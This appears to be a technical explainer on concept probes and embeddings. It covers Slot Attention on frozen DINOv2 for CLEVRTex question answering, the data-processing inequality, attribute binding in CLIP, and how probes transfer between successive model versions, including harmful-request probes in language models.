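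| Network | R², properties from embedding | R², embedding from properties |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A random network passes the ordinary probe test because, with enough random features, some linear combination of them approximates almost any smooth property. In the second test, most of the variation in its embeddings has no linear relation to the properties. Six pretrained vision models had more structure than a random network, but the tested properties were far from dominating their embeddings. A low score on the second test is no reason to discard a probe, since an embedding of a photograph should hold much besides the few properties under study. But probes may be less reliable on unfamiliar images when most of the variation lies outside the directions they read.

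### Object-centric models built on frozen features

Kapl and colleagues compared a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, with an object-centric model built on it. In the object-centric model, DINOv2 stays frozen while a Slot Attention module learns to reconstruct its output from seven slots, so the study compares two ways of using the same frozen encoder. A transformer then used each representation to answer questions about the image, so the study doesn't test linear projections.

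CLEVRTex is a collection of computer-generated scenes with rich textures. Each object has one of 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials, for a total of 192 combinations. Kapl and colleagues reserved 20% of the combinations for testing. The training images contained 80% of the combinations in the easy version, 40% in the medium one and 20% in the hard one. The table gives the percentage of questions about the reserved combinations that each model answered correctly. Models given only the questions scored about 42%.

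| Question-answering model | Representation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (2 layers) | DINOv2 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| | Object-centric version | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| | True list of properties | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 |
| Larger (5 layers) | DINOv2 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| | Object-centric version | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| | True list of properties | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

With the small model, using slots raised scores by 5.6 to 12.3 points (calculated before rounding). With the larger one, plain DINOv2 scored 2.9 points higher than the object-centric model on the easy version, 3.0 lower on the medium one and nearly the same on the hard one. Its lead on the easy version depended on the number of slots, since the object-centric model scored 85.7 with 11 slots instead of 7.

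The benefit of slots comes from more than having fewer vectors. Kapl and colleagues also reduced DINOv2's 256 vectors to seven, either by clustering them or with a learned attention layer. Clustering lowered the small model's accuracy by 3 to 17 points, and the attention layer lowered it by 1 to 5. But the gains from slots were specific to CLEVRTex; on the other two collections, slots changed the small model's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points.

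When given the true list of every object's properties, the larger model scored 99.2% on the easy version but only 76.2% on the hard one. Much of the difficulty with new combinations therefore lies in the model that uses the representation, so a better embedding alone wouldn't remove it.

Slots also reduce the computation needed for question answering. One training step of the question-answering model took about four times as much computation with DINOv2's 256 vectors as with seven slots. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, another collection, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much computation as the slots to match their best accuracy, and with three times as much it finished 3.5 points ahead. These comparisons exclude the 300,000 steps spent training the slots, so slots save computation overall only if the slot model is reused enough to offset that training.

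### What the encoder has discarded

A projection can't recover information that the encoder has thrown away. Let c be a concept, x the input, z its embedding and P a projection. The data-processing inequality states that

I(c; Pz) ≤ I(c; z) ≤ I(c; x),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable tells us about another. Suppose an encoder preserves the colour of an object in 60% of images, and in the rest gives red and blue versions of the object the same embedding. If the colours are equally common, no probe can exceed 60% + ½ × 40% = 80% accuracy. A non-linear probe has the same ceiling, and so does an edit that tries to preserve the original colour.

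The inequality means the seven slots can't hold more information about an image than the DINOv2 vectors they came from, but it doesn't limit how easy that information is to use. The slots raised the small model's accuracy by up to 12.3 points. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, found the same pattern on other collections, including real photographs. With a two-layer model, DINOv2 did worse than slots, but it nearly caught up with five layers. They conclude that DINOv2 contains the relevant information less explicitly.

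Slots built on frozen features therefore lack whatever information the encoder lost. An autoencoder trained from the pixels, like that of Sun and colleagues, can avoid this loss, but only if its training objective rewards keeping the detail. Before retraining, a researcher can encode pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. If the two embeddings in each pair are identical, no projection can recover the concept. If they differ consistently, the problem may be the probe or the number of labels.

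### Which property belongs to which object

The sum in the theorem describes one object at a time. If an encoder added a vector for every property in a scene, the embedding would lose which properties belong to the same object. A red cube beside a blue sphere would get the same embedding as a blue cube beside a red sphere. Researchers call this the binding problem. A linear probe could detect that the scene contains something red and something round, but no probe could determine whether the round thing is red.

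A single vector can preserve which property belongs to which object if the encoder represents "colour of the cube" and "colour of the sphere" separately, or binds properties to objects with filler-role codes. CLIP seems to do something like this. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes can read which attribute goes with which object from both the image embeddings and the text embeddings, even as the number of objects grows. CLIP still often matches images with captions as if each were a bag of words, apparently because its two encoders represent the pairing of attributes and objects differently. Applying a linear map to the text embeddings improved the matching, with both encoders frozen.

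Other single-vector models do much worse. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested variational autoencoders that represent a whole scene as one vector. Even with 320,000 training images, a 20-layer question-answering model and 3 million training steps, these autoencoders answered fewer questions correctly than Slot Attention or DINOv2 did with 40,000 images, two layers and 600,000 steps. The result covers only small autoencoders trained on one collection of scenes, but it is a good reason to test binding directly before relying on a concept direction in scenes with several objects. A researcher can do this by training a probe to distinguish images that contain the same properties in different pairings, such as the two scenes above.

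### When the model changes

A concept direction is specific to one encoder. Another encoder trained from scratch has different coordinates, and perhaps a different number of them, so the researcher has to fit a new weight vector or learn a map between the two embedding spaces.

When the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, the old direction may still work. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base language models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' area under the ROC curve on the original prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

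These results are compatible because a direction rotated by 30 degrees still has 87% of its length along the original direction (cos 30° = 0.87). In the models trained on written reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, slightly more than expected from the angles alone. A measured rotation is therefore a poor reason to discard a probe without testing it.

Whether a probe can be reused may depend on where it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between versions of language models from before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes that read the tokens of a text changed little, but those that read the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partially.

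If the labelled examples still exist, refitting takes one pass of those examples through the new model and another regression. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) addresses cases where the examples have been deleted or belong to another company, and transfers probes between language models using only unlabelled text. The simplest probes, based on the difference between class means, transferred best, matching or beating logistic regression tuned on the original model.
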